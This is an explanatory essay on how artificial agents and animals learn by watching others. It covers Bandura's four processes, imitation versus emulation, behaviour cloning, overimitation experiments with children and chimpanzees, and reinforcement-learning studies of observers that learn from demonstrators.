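# How artificial agents learn by watching others, and what they miss when they copy behaviour without its reasons

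## What does it mean for an artificial agent to learn by watching?

Observational learning is a change in what an agent does or knows that comes from watching another agent act. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a child, a pigeon, a robot, or a program that steers a figure through a simulated maze. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in animals for more than a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up largely because of the drawbacks of the main alternative, trial and error. A robot that learns only that way may need thousands or millions of attempts, and some of its errors break things. If it can watch an agent that already knows the task, it may skip many of those attempts.

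The demonstrator is the agent that acts, whether or not it means to teach, and the observer is the agent that watches. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) wrote that an agent learns by observation if watching another agent in a shared environment changes its behaviour or gives it information. An observer that gains information has therefore learned, even if it never does what the demonstrator did. Borsa and colleagues took this point from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that observational learning does not strictly require the observer to duplicate anything. Bandura (1971) also noted in *Social Learning Theory* that people grow inhibited about an action after seeing others punished for it. Similarly, a robot that sees another robot skid on a wet floor and then takes a different corridor has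 learned by watching.

Some psychologists use a narrower definition. Zentall, in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, required the observer's behaviour to resemble the demonstrator's behaviour or its products. This makes experiments cleaner, because experimenters can count matching actions. But Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, had already pointed out a drawback: matching behaviour had become the only outcome that researchers widely recognised, and they had paid little attention to anything else an observer might learn. The wider definition seems better for artificial agents because robots come in different shapes. A robot with wheels may learn a good deal from a demonstrator with legs without being able to match any of its movements.

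Heyes also set out a minimal standard for learning, which is that an experience at one time causes a detectable change in behaviour at a later time. Merely following another agent does not meet this standard. For example, a robot has learned nothing if it follows another through an open door but could not find the door again by itself.

### Four processes and a latched door

Suppose one robot watches another at a closed door with a charging dock behind it. A lamp above the door turns green when the dock is free. The demonstrator waits for green, lifts the latch with its gripper, pulls the door open and drives through. An hour later, the observer's battery runs low. Bandura named four processes that must work for the observer to benefit from what it saw: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation.

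Attention comes first because, as Bandura wrote, people who watch a model may miss the relevant features or misperceive them. The machine counterpart of attention is perception, the layers of a neural network that turn raw pixels into something the rest of the network can use. The observer's camera takes in the demonstrator's paint, the wall and the floor, and the latch fills perhaps a few dozen pixels. If the perception layers discard the latch, no later stage can recover it.

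The second process is retention, which corresponds to memory in an artificial agent. Bandura thought that people store what they see partly as images and partly as verbal codes, so that a route through a maze becomes a string of right and left turns such as RLRRL. He compared immediate copying to drawing a car parked in front of you, and delayed copying to drawing it from memory. Many artificial observers use a recurrent network, which maintains an internal state over time, while others keep the last few camera frames. Even immediate copying takes some memory. As Borsa and colleagues pointed out, an observer that sees the demonstrator's position but not its commands has to compare at least two successive observations to work out which action came between them. For example, a single frame of a gripper on a latch doesn't show whether the gripper is lifting the latch or lowering it.

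Then the observer has to act. Bandura gave the example of a child who has learned how to drive by watching and can make each of the movements, but is too short to operate the controls. Our robot may have a gripper that does not reach the latch. Matching what another body did with actions of one's own is called the correspondence problem. Even when the bodies are identical, the circumstances may differ. The observer may stop half a metre to the left of where the demonstrator stood, or the door may be stiffer than before. Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, argued that because a skill must constantly vary with circumstances, a one-to-one mapping from memory to movement is not enough. The performer needs "a generative conception" of the skill, an abstract specification from which many variations can follow.

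The comparison with machines is loosest for motivation. Bandura separated acquiring a behaviour from performing it, because people do not perform everything they learn. Similarly, a robot with a full battery might know how to open the door but leave it shut. Bandura thought incentives mostly determine whether observers use what they have already learned, though he allowed that they also affect what people attend to and rehearse. The machine counterpart is reward, a number that the designer arranges for the agent to receive when things go well. When an artificial agent learns from reward, training adjusts the network's perception, memory and choice of action together, in whatever direction increases reward, so the agent learns to notice latches only if noticing them has led to more reward.

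The list is useful for diagnosis. If the observer drives straight past the door, any of the four processes may be at fault, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone. Success is also ambiguous, and that ambiguity matters more for safety.

### What the observer may have picked up

An observer that reaches the door and opens it may have learned only that the door is worth visiting. Psychologists call this local enhancement when a demonstrator's activity draws attention to a place, and stimulus enhancement when it draws attention to a kind of object. Zentall recounts Konrad Lorenz's observation that ducks in a pen may ignore a hole big enough to escape through unless they happen to be near another duck as it leaves. A robot that had learned only where to go would move to the door and try different actions until it opened.

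*Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning* (Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning by watching can take very little machinery. The robots had to find out which objects made a sound and which actions produced it. Each robot kept a score between 0 and 1 for every colour, size and shape, and always chose the object with the highest-scoring features. One of the social strategies only adjusted these scores. When the partner handled a green object, the observer's score for green rose by 0.2 and its score for every other colour fell by 0.1. All four social strategies tested beat exploring alone, particularly when sound-making objects were rare.

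Alternatively, the observer may have learned facts about the environment, such as that the latch holds the door shut and that the door swings outwards. It could learn these without a demonstrator. Experimenters check for this with a "ghost" control, in which the apparatus moves by itself. If a hidden motor lifts the latch and the observer benefits just as much, the demonstrator's actions contributed nothing. Zentall describes a similar comparison in chimpanzees. After watching another chimpanzee spit water into a cylinder to float a peanut to the top, they did the same, but they were just as likely to spit after watching a human pour the water in, so they had learned that water raises the peanut.

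Emulation is reproducing the demonstrator's result by any actions that work. For example, the robot might nudge the latch up with its elbow. (Zentall uses the word more broadly, to include learning how the environment works.) Imitation is copying the actions themselves, so the robot lifts the latch with its gripper because that is what it saw. The standard way to isolate imitation is to have demonstrators produce the same effect in two different ways. In an experiment by Akins and Zentall, some quail saw a demonstrator peck at a small metal plate for food, and others saw a demonstrator step on it. The observers then tended to use the same part of the body as the bird they had watched. Since the plate moved identically in both cases, neither its location nor its movement can account for the difference.

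These categories are better suited to classifying the influences on an observer than the observers themselves. Heyes stressed that one demonstration can influence an observer in several ways at once. A robot could easily be drawn to the door, learn which way it swings and copy the grip, all from the same ten-second demonstration.

An observer can copy actions (imitation) or results (emulation) with or without understanding the goal, so the evidence does not support ranking imitation as mindless and emulation as clever. Cakmak and colleagues reserved "imitation" for copying an action to get the same result with the same goal, and used "mimicking" for copying without appreciating the purpose. The broader usage, in which imitation means copying actions whether or not the observer understands their purpose, is more convenient when that understanding is in doubt. Emulation is not a reliable sign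 of understanding either, since an observer might reproduce a result simply because it saw the result, without grasping why anyone wanted it. *The direct perception hypothesis*, a paper on how perceiving an intention affects copying, reviews the long dispute on this point. On the other side, 18-month-old children complete actions that they have only seen fail, which suggests that they do pick up the goal.

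### How training produces a policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it perceives and remembers. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π assigns to action a in situation s. Training means changing the weights, and there are two main ways to do it.

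Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The door robot might receive one point for reaching the dock and none for looking at the other robot. It then learns to watch only if watching gets it to the dock more often or sooner.

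Behaviour cloning works from a record that pairs each situation the demonstrator faced with the action taken, written (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), and so on. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy π gives high probability to each recorded action, typically by maximising the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). The policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, and the robot then carries out those predictions. The method needs no reward and no trial and error.

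Behaviour cloning gives the observer more than watching would, because the record includes the commands that the demonstrator sent to its motors, which a camera does not capture. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call data that include the actions "demonstrations" and data without them "observations". Another survey, *Learning from Observation* (2025), treats learning from observations as closer to how people learn, since people typically imitate without any explicit record of the other person's actions.

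Whichever method the engineers choose, the robot will later meet situations that differ from those it was trained on. This is called distribution shift. It can happen when the robot meets a new door, with a latch that slides where the old ones lifted. Less obviously, the robot's own mistakes can cause it. If a cloned policy stops the robot ten centimetres short, the robot sees the latch from an angle that appears nowhere in the record, because the demonstrator never stopped short. Its next action is partly a guess, and a bad guess can take it even further from the situations it was trained on.

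### Two timescales of learning

"The robot learned to open the door by watching" can mean two things. Training may have stored the skill in the robot's weights, so that it can open the door long afterwards without a demonstrator. Or the weights may have stayed fixed while the robot learned within a single episode, one continuous run at the task. In that case, the robot meets an unfamiliar door, sees a demonstrator lift the latch, holds this in memory and lifts the latch itself a minute later. Training gave the robot a way of using demonstrators, but the fact about this particular latch is stored only in the network's temporary internal state and is lost if that memory is cleared. A language model that picks up a format from an example in its prompt is also learning with fixed weights.

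Heyes's standard, a change now that shows up later, covers both cases, but they fail differently. An agent can become excellent at using a demonstrator while its weights retain almost nothing about the task. Borsa and colleagues trained an agent that followed its demonstrator to the goal even in an unfamiliar layout, but it failed without the demonstrator until they hid the demonstrator for a growing share of training. So any report that an agent has learned from another needs to specify whether the demonstrator was still present during the test and, if not, how long it had been gone.

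### Reasons and understanding

The demonstrator at the door had three kinds of reasons for what it did. Its goal was to reach the charging dock, its cue was the green lamp, and there were conditions under which opening the door was right, some of which may never have come up. Suppose it is a fire door, which is fine to open on an ordinary day but dangerous to open when the room behind it is burning. If the observer watched for a month in which nothing burned, it cannot tell from what it saw whether the rule is "open the door on green" or "open the door on green unless there is a fire".

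Here, an observer understands a behaviour if it changes the behaviour appropriately when the goal, the cues or the conditions change. This is testable. If the dock is moved into the corridor, a robot that has learned the goal stops opening the door. If the lamp stays red and everything else is unchanged, a robot that has learned the cue waits. If the far room fills with smoke, a robot that has learned the condition leaves the latch alone. A robot may pass one of these tests and fail the others. Bandura's "generative conception" is an older, related idea, but he was mainly concerned with varying how a skill is executed. A robot could do that by adjusting its grip to each latch, without having learned when to leave one shut.

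Engineers draw a similar distinction. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast methods that learn "how" an expert solves a task with methods that try to infer "why" the expert behaves as it does. The second kind, called inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. That reward mainly describes the demonstrator's goal, and which lamp the demonstrator was looking at is a separate question.

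A fair objection is that the test is too easy. Given enough recordings of fire drills, plain behaviour cloning would produce a robot that leaves the door shut during fire drills, and it seems generous to call that understanding. The natural response is to count only changes that were absent from training. Understanding then becomes a matter of degree, relative to the changes someone thought to try, and the test doesn't show whether the robot comprehends anything as a person would. But some test of this kind is unavoidable, because copying accuracy can't measure understanding. When the dock is behind the door, the lamp is green and nothing is on fire, a robot that has all three reasons and a robot that has none will lift the latch in exactly the same way.

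## Is copying without understanding a mistake in animals and people?

Researchers have to establish that an animal copied at all before they can ask whether it understands what it copied. A budgerigar that takes the lid off a food cup after watching another bird do so may have been hungry and worked out how to remove it on its own.

### The two-option test

In 1965 Dawson and Foss tested for this with the same kind of comparison that Akins and Zentall later made with quail. They covered a food cup with a flat square lid that a budgerigar could edge off with its beak, lift off with its beak or dislodge with a foot. Each observer watched a demonstrator that used one of these methods. All the observers saw a lid come off and another bird eat, so if they had then worked out the problem for themselves, their method should not have depended on which demonstrator they had watched. Galef and colleagues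 (1986) recount in *Imitation learning in budgerigars* that each of the five observers used its own demonstrator's method. Five birds choosing at random among three methods would all match their demonstrators about once in 243 tries. Real birds don't choose at random, and most budgerigars may well prefer the beak, but a general preference would push every observer the same way, whichever bird it had watched. The comparison needs only two methods, so it is called a "two-option test" (researchers usually write "two-action test").

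The experiment's logic has held up better than its result. Galef and colleagues first failed to repeat the result, which they attributed to ambiguities in the original methods, and then confirmed it with a modified procedure. Heyes and Saggerson (2002), in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, describe the confirmed effect as brief and of marginal significance, and list other attempts that failed. In their own, more convincing experiment, they gave 28 young observers a food box with a blue stopper and a black one, each of which could be pulled up or pushed down. Observers got food whichever stopper they removed and in whichever direction, so the reward did not favour matching the demonstrator. Three birds never removed a stopper. The other 25 tended to use their demonstrator's direction from their first removal onwards, and the effect lasted for at least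 24 trials.

Even so, Heyes and Saggerson concluded only that budgerigars are capable of imitation or emulation, because the stopper also moved up or down and the birds may have copied its movement. The quail experiment is better evidence of imitation. Neither experiment can show whether a bird knows why a method works, because every method the birds saw did work, and testing this requires a demonstrator that does something useless.

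### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built a box with two holes. The front hole led to a tube with food in it, while a barrier blocked any tool pushed into the top hole. A human demonstrator first performed useless actions at the top hole, knocking on the bolt that covered it, removing the bolt and pushing a metal rod in. She then opened a door at the front and used the same rod to get the food. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched this three times before their first turn. Each worked with an opaque box and with a clear one, which was identical except that the barrier was visible. Sixteen children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries also took part, trying to get a sticker instead of food.

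Horner and Whiten counted how often each observer put the rod into each hole. The table gives the median percentage of insertions into the useless hole.

| Observers | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Copying the useless step on the opaque box was reasonable, since the chimpanzees couldn't see which steps mattered. They nearly stopped doing it once they could see the barrier. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box became opaque, so they had apparently applied what they had learned. In two further tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that would miss it, and a rake with a clear path over one behind a transparent barrier.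 They therefore probably ignored the top hole because they saw that the rod couldn't reach the food, which is a modest kind of understanding.

The children went on using the top hole even when they could see that it led nowhere. The experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had then left the room. To test whether details were copied too, Horner and Whiten had given the box a door that could be either lifted or slid open, and the children nearly always used the method they had seen. The chimpanzees also copied this detail, though less closely. Those that had seen the door lifted then lifted it in a median of 96% of openings, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slid. So the chimpanzees could copy a technique, but did so more selectively than the children. Bandura distinguished acquiring a behaviour from performing it, so the chimpanzees may even have remembered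 the useless step and left it out.

The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children for each order of boxes. The demonstrator was human, so a child may have had more reason than a chimpanzee to think that an adult's odd behaviour was meant for it. But later work has not overturned the contrast between the two species. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review otherwise sceptical of several claims about human uniqueness, there is still no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

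### Trying to stop children

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the children's behaviour "overimitation", which means copying steps that the observer could see are unnecessary for the goal. They reasoned that if children do this to please an adult or out of habit, it should be easy to talk them out of it.

Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, adding a pointless action each time, such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions he had to do and which were "silly", and praised them for right answers. Then he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again with a pointless step, told the child to get it out "however you want" and left. The training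 mostly failed to stop the children from copying the pointless step. Few of the 62 other children who had never seen the adult open the objects touched the useless mechanisms. Watching the adult multiplied the odds of using the useless mechanism by 5 on one object, 22 on another and 147 on the third. The children who had done best in training copied just as much as the rest.

The children may still have thought that copying was the point of the game, so the experimenter told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. On two of the three objects, the children operated the useless mechanism about as often as before. On the third they did so less, but still four times as often as children who had never watched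 the adult. Finally, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out, but copying did not fall significantly.

That last result does not rule out a moderate fall, because it comes from only 29 children divided between two objects. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, also reports a conflicting result from a similar covert test by McGuigan and Robertson (2015). In that test, children of about the same age switched to the efficient method once they thought the experiment had ended.

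The children in the first experiment also copied less exactly than the main result suggests. One object was a cage that the adult rotated for no reason, using an awkward handle near its axis. Of the children who saw this and copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to do it, usually by using a better-placed handle. They cared about doing the step efficiently, but they still did it even though it was unnecessary.

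### Infants and the lamp

Infants sometimes look more discerning than these preschoolers. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a touch-sensitive lamp by pressing it with her forehead. For 13 infants, the adult's hands were free. For the other 14, she was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of the second. The researchers interpreted this to mean that infants copied the adult when her hands were free because they assumed she had a good reason to use her head, and copied her less when the blanket gave her a reason that didn't apply to them.

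This result became famous, but those percentages amount to nine infants in one group and three in the other. Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket was simply distracting. When they let infants get used to the sight of it for five minutes before the demonstration, copying in the blanket condition rose to about 70%. In a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, the German research organisation, Moritz Daum argued that if infants were reasoning about the blanket, a longer look at it should, if anything, have lowered the rate. He said rational thinking "can be ruled out" as the explanation at this age. That seems too strong for one experiment, but selective copying is poor evidence of reasoning if the infants who failed to copy weren't paying attention.

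Hoehl and colleagues also distinguish this kind of copying from overimitation. Pressing a lamp with your forehead is odd but turns it on, whereas putting a rod in the top hole achieves nothing. So infants could be sensible about odd methods, and older children could still copy useless steps.

People continue to copy useless actions as they grow up. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments by Gellén and Buttelmann in which 14-month-olds copied selectively, but this selectivity disappeared during the second year. Older children copied the odd action whatever the adult's circumstances, and looked at her while they did it or just afterwards. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, a paper on overimitation, reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. The artificial setting of a laboratory cannot fully explain this copying. In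 *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an accomplice, posing as a visitor, open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all the useless steps, without knowing they were in an experiment.

### Why people overimitate

Lyons and colleagues think overimitation is a causal error. When a child sees an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object, the child automatically assumes each action is part of how the object works. The best evidence comes from another of their experiments, which Hoehl and colleagues describe. An adult performed a useless action on an empty container next to the one that held the reward. Five-year-olds copied the action when a bridge joined the two containers. When there was a gap, so that the action could not affect the reward, they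 performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The gap should not have mattered if they were copying just to be sociable.

But children also copy actions that they apparently know are useless. In one experiment covered by the same review, children who copied an irrelevant action were more likely to call it "silly" afterwards. In others, children copied steps that the adult performed after getting the reward, so they are unlikely to have thought those steps helped.

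A social explanation fits such cases better. Nielsen and Blank showed children two adults, only one of whom used the useless steps, and then had one adult leave. The children tended to copy whichever adult stayed. That looks like affiliation, the wish to get on with someone or be like them. Yet children also tell a puppet that it is doing the task wrong when it leaves out the useless step. Wanting the adult to like them doesn't explain this, but it makes more sense if they have taken the step to be a rule, as in a game or a ceremony. Children don't follow such rules blindly, though. Keupp and colleagues found that they copied a useless step less when it made the experimenter lose something valuable.

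Hoehl and colleagues conclude that both causal beliefs and social motives matter, and that the balance depends on the situation. In the experiment with the gap, the children were alone and had been discouraged from doing anything silly. When the experimenter stays in the room, children sometimes copy actions that have no physical connection with the reward. Their conclusion seems the most plausible, although it is flexible enough to fit almost any result.

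The remaining explanation is that copying everything is a sensible default. Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini suggested that children follow a rule of thumb of copying whatever a competent person does on purpose. The rule usually works because most deliberate actions have some function, but it fails when an experimenter adds an action that has none. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) list a related account, in which children assume at first that every action is somehow relevant and may refine the routine later. Some evidence fits this. Children are less likely to adopt useless steps if they have already explored the box by themselves or seen the efficient method. However, a sensible default explains why people might have this tendency, not what a particular child is thinking. A child could follow the default because of a mistaken causal belief, or because "this is how we do it".

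Comparing copying rates across experiments is a poor way to settle the question. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that many scoring schemes give a child the same credit for tapping a box once as for tapping it five times, and that experimenters differ in how they respond when a child asks a question. They also note that nearly all the tasks end in a visible result, such as a sticker. Outside the laboratory, people perform many sequences of actions whose results they cannot see, and the case for copying is strongest for those sequences.

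### Techniques that nobody understands

The standard example of useful copying without understanding is the preparation of manioc, or cassava, whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich described how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Most of these steps look pointless to the person doing them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause harm that appears only after years of eating the root. A cook who dropped every step without a visible purpose would save hours but might slowly poison her family. Henrich argued that people do better here by copying faithfully than by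 insisting on a reason for each step. He added that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without the processing methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem in Africa centuries later.

An unnecessary step on a puzzle box wastes a few seconds, whereas leaving out a necessary step can be disastrous. If an observer can't tell which steps are necessary, copying all of them is safer, provided the technique is a good one to begin with. The manioc case doesn't show how the technique became good, because nobody recorded its development. People who understood part of it may have helped develop it.

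Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technique can improve without people understanding it better. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. The wheel went faster if its weights were close to the axle, which made it easier to turn (a low moment of inertia), and if its centre of mass was high and towards the front, which gave it a better start. These aims partly conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to turn.

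Students in Lille worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then predicted, for ten pairs of wheels, which would be faster or whether there would be no difference. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person's final wheel to 145.7 for the fifth person's. This cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25 and closed roughly 70% of the gap to the best possible speed. Understanding did not improve over the same five generations, with the average score on the prediction test going from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

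Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but their wheels did not improve any sooner. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Students who received no theory but happened to try only one kind of wheel showed a similar pattern, so an incomplete theory probably made students less likely to discover the other factor by narrowing what they tried.

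These students had some understanding from the start, however. Random guessing among three answers would score about 3.3, and the students' early arrangements already tended to place the weight high and forward. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, called it "flawlessly executed" but objected that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he said. The experiment shows that a technique can improve while understanding stays the same, but it does not show that understanding contributes nothing.

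The students also had an advantage that manioc growers lack. They saw the speed of every wheel they inherited or tried, so they could keep a good change and drop a bad one within minutes. When the harm takes years to appear, copying can preserve a good technique, but it preserves pointless or harmful steps just as well, and it doesn't reveal when conditions have changed. Sweet varieties of manioc contain far less cyanide, but a family that switched to one and kept copying its grandparents would still grate the roots, wash them and wait two days before eating.

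## Will an agent learn to watch another if it is rewarded only for its own task?

A child or a chimpanzee will usually look at a demonstrator. An untrained neural network has no such tendency, and another agent is just a pattern in its input, like a wall. A designer could reward the agent for watching or copying, but then its watching would be unsurprising. Rewarding it only for its own task is more informative, because this tests whether it learns to watch without being directly rewarded for doing so.

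Kamal Ndousse gave a safety reason for asking this question in a project post, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020). If agents learn from one another without any encouragement, the cause lies in their situation, so we should expect other capable agents in similar situations to do the same. His example was automated stockbrokers that pick up skills from each other.

### A goal that only the demonstrator knows

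Borsa and colleagues tested this in 2017 in a simulated grid with two rooms. In each episode, the goal was placed at random in one of the rooms' eight corners. The demonstrator always knew which corner and went straight there. The observer earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for following or copying the demonstrator.

The observer saw the whole grid from above. When this view included the goal, the presence of a demonstrator did not affect how fast the observer learned or its final performance. When the goal was hidden, observers with and without a demonstrator did equally well early in training, but those with one did better later. An agent that ignores the demonstrator can only go from corner to corner, and will have to visit 4.5 of them on average, while one that watches can at least rule out one of the rooms.

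Borsa and colleagues then added more rooms. In the largest layout, lone agents that couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to reach it at all. Observers that had trained with a demonstrator in the smaller layouts succeeded almost immediately.

In a harder version, the observer saw only a window about the size of one room, so it had to keep up with the demonstrator to learn anything from it. The demonstrator didn't help when the world was a single room, but in larger layouts it helped even when the goal was visible at close range, because its path showed where the goal was before the observer could see it.

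### When a demonstrator can add something

To explain these results, Borsa and colleagues split the observer's situation into two parts. The controllable part, s_c, is what the observer's own actions can change, such as its position. The uncontrollable part, s_u, is what it can see but cannot affect, which here means the demonstrator. They assumed that the two parts change independently:

P(s_c′, s_u′ | s_c, s_u, a) = P(s_c′ | s_c, a) × P(s_u′ | s_u)

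The primes mark the next time step. The observer's next position depends only on its current position and its action a, and the demonstrator's depends only on its own current position and fixed policy. They also assumed that the demonstrator doesn't affect the observer's reward. So the demonstrator never blocks the observer's way, holds a door open for it or gets to the prize first.

Seeing a demonstrator expands the observer's choice of policies from those of the form π(a | s_c) to those of the form π(a | s_c, s_u). The larger set includes every policy in the smaller one, because a policy can take the same action wherever the demonstrator is. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as the smaller set's best, and strictly better if the demonstrator's movements reveal something useful that the observer cannot otherwise see, such as which corner holds the goal. This shows only that a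 good policy exists, and training may not find it.

There are also conditions under which the demonstrator adds nothing. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a DeepMind paper about an agent that remembers a demonstration, sets them out. Suppose the observer sees everything relevant, including the goal, and the demonstrator has no effect on its reward. Suppose also that the observer learns a lookup table with a separate entry, Q(s, a), for the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Now compare two situations that differ only in where the demonstrator is standing. The observer's best route is the same in both and earns the same reward, so the correct entries are identical:

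Q(s_c, s_u, a) = Q(s_c, a) for every s_u

Reward therefore gives the observer no reason to act differently when the demonstrator moves. The demonstrator may even slow the observer's learning. If each agent can be in 100 places, the table has to cover 10,000 situations instead of 100, and nothing learned about one situation carries over to another.

The demonstrator can matter once either assumption fails. If the goal is hidden, two situations that call for different actions may look the same to the observer, and the demonstrator's movements help to tell them apart. A neural network also uses the same weights for all situations rather than a separate entry for each, so "go where the other agent goes" may be easier to learn than a complete set of routes.

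The argument assumes that the observer learns only from what happens to itself. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), the observer also learns from the demonstrator's experience. Such an observer can benefit from watching even when it sees everything, because it finds out sooner which actions lead where. Once it has mastered the task, though, it gains nothing more from watching.

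### Why ordinary learners ignored the experts

Borsa and colleagues' demonstrator knew something that the observer didn't. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) examined whether an observer would also learn from demonstrators that were merely more skilled.

The main world was a 13-by-13 grid with three identical goal tiles, which agents had to visit repeatedly in an order they could not see. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each correct tile after that, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. The two demonstrators had learned to work out the order with few mistakes. Agents also turned from red to blue as they earned points, so an observer could see which of them were doing well.

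Three tiles allow only two orders, so an agent that has reached its first tile and guesses the next is equally likely to gain 1 point or lose 1.5, an average loss of 0.25. A skilled agent still benefits from guessing, because it then knows the order for the rest of the episode. An unskilled agent can't use what it finds out, so it learns to stay away from the tiles. Every ordinary reinforcement learner that Ndousse and colleagues trained, with or without demonstrators, ended up collecting its first point and stopping.

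They traced this to the way reinforcement learning changes the weights. In a basic policy-gradient method, the change is proportional to

∑ₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action at time t more likely, and Rₜ is the total reward that the agent itself received afterwards. When Rₜ is zero, that step contributes nothing, whatever the agent was looking at. An observer that earns nothing in an episode therefore ends it with the same weights, even if it saw another agent unlock a door that it has never managed to open itself. Much the same is true of an agent that has collected its one point and is standing still while the demonstrators go round. Borsa and colleagues' observers did have some reward to learn from, because even an agent that ignored the demonstrator would find the goal fairly often.

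Ndousse and colleagues dealt with this by also training the network to predict its next view of the grid from its current view and its own action. Training reduced the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted views, |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|. The demonstrators move about in that view, so the network can't predict it accurately without tracking where they are and where they tend to go. The prediction error also gave the network a training signal at every step, including the many steps without reward.

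With this auxiliary task, most of the five runs with demonstrators did better than the demonstrators, although some failed completely. Agents that trained alone with the same task still stopped after one point, so better prediction was not enough without a demonstrator to watch. The successful observers waited while a demonstrator tried the tiles and suffered the consequences of any mistakes, then followed it. In the 2019 version of their paper, Borsa and colleagues had a demonstrator choose blindly between two identical fruits, then change colour to show whether its choice was good or bad. Here too, observers with memory learned to let the demonstrator go first.

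The observers in the tile world were still rewarded only for their own task, but reward alone had not made them watch. The colours, which the designers had added to make success visible, also helped. The networks were tiny by current standards, with about 670,000 weights, and Ndousse and colleagues trained most of them on a desktop computer. The failure of the ordinary learners is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger agent would do. The zero in the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, but a large network that has already learned to represent other agents may not need the extra task.

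### When watching is worth the trouble

Even with the prediction task, agents learned to rely on the demonstrators only when mistakes were penalised. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the 1.5-point penalty, the agents worked out the order for themselves. In his project post, Ndousse also reports that when agents could find the goal in a cluttered grid fairly easily on their own, the presence of experts did not help them.

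The change from ignoring others to following them can be sharp. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 agents searching for 100 invisible targets. Each agent learned independently and earned a point for every target it found. It could see other agents within a certain range, and whether they had just found a target. When the range was short, agents did no better than agents that could not see others. Beyond a threshold, about 6 steps in one setting, their success rate jumped because they had learned to wander at random until they saw a successful neighbour, then head straight for it. When there were more targets, agents needed a longer range before they switched, because searching alone still worked well.

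Competition also delayed the switch. In one version, a target that any agent had found disappeared briefly for everyone. Following a successful agent nearby was then useless because its target would still be missing when the follower arrived, but a more distant agent was worth following because its target might be back by then. The agents ended up in clusters even though none was rewarded for being near others.

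*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a game modelled on Minecraft, where agents gather materials and make tools to complete up to 22 achievements. Observers that could see experts completed 14.44 achievements on average, compared with 15.44 for those that couldn't. Adding Ndousse and colleagues' prediction task raised the first group's average to 15.44. Ye and colleagues concluded that, with existing methods, the agents could learn little from experts in this game.

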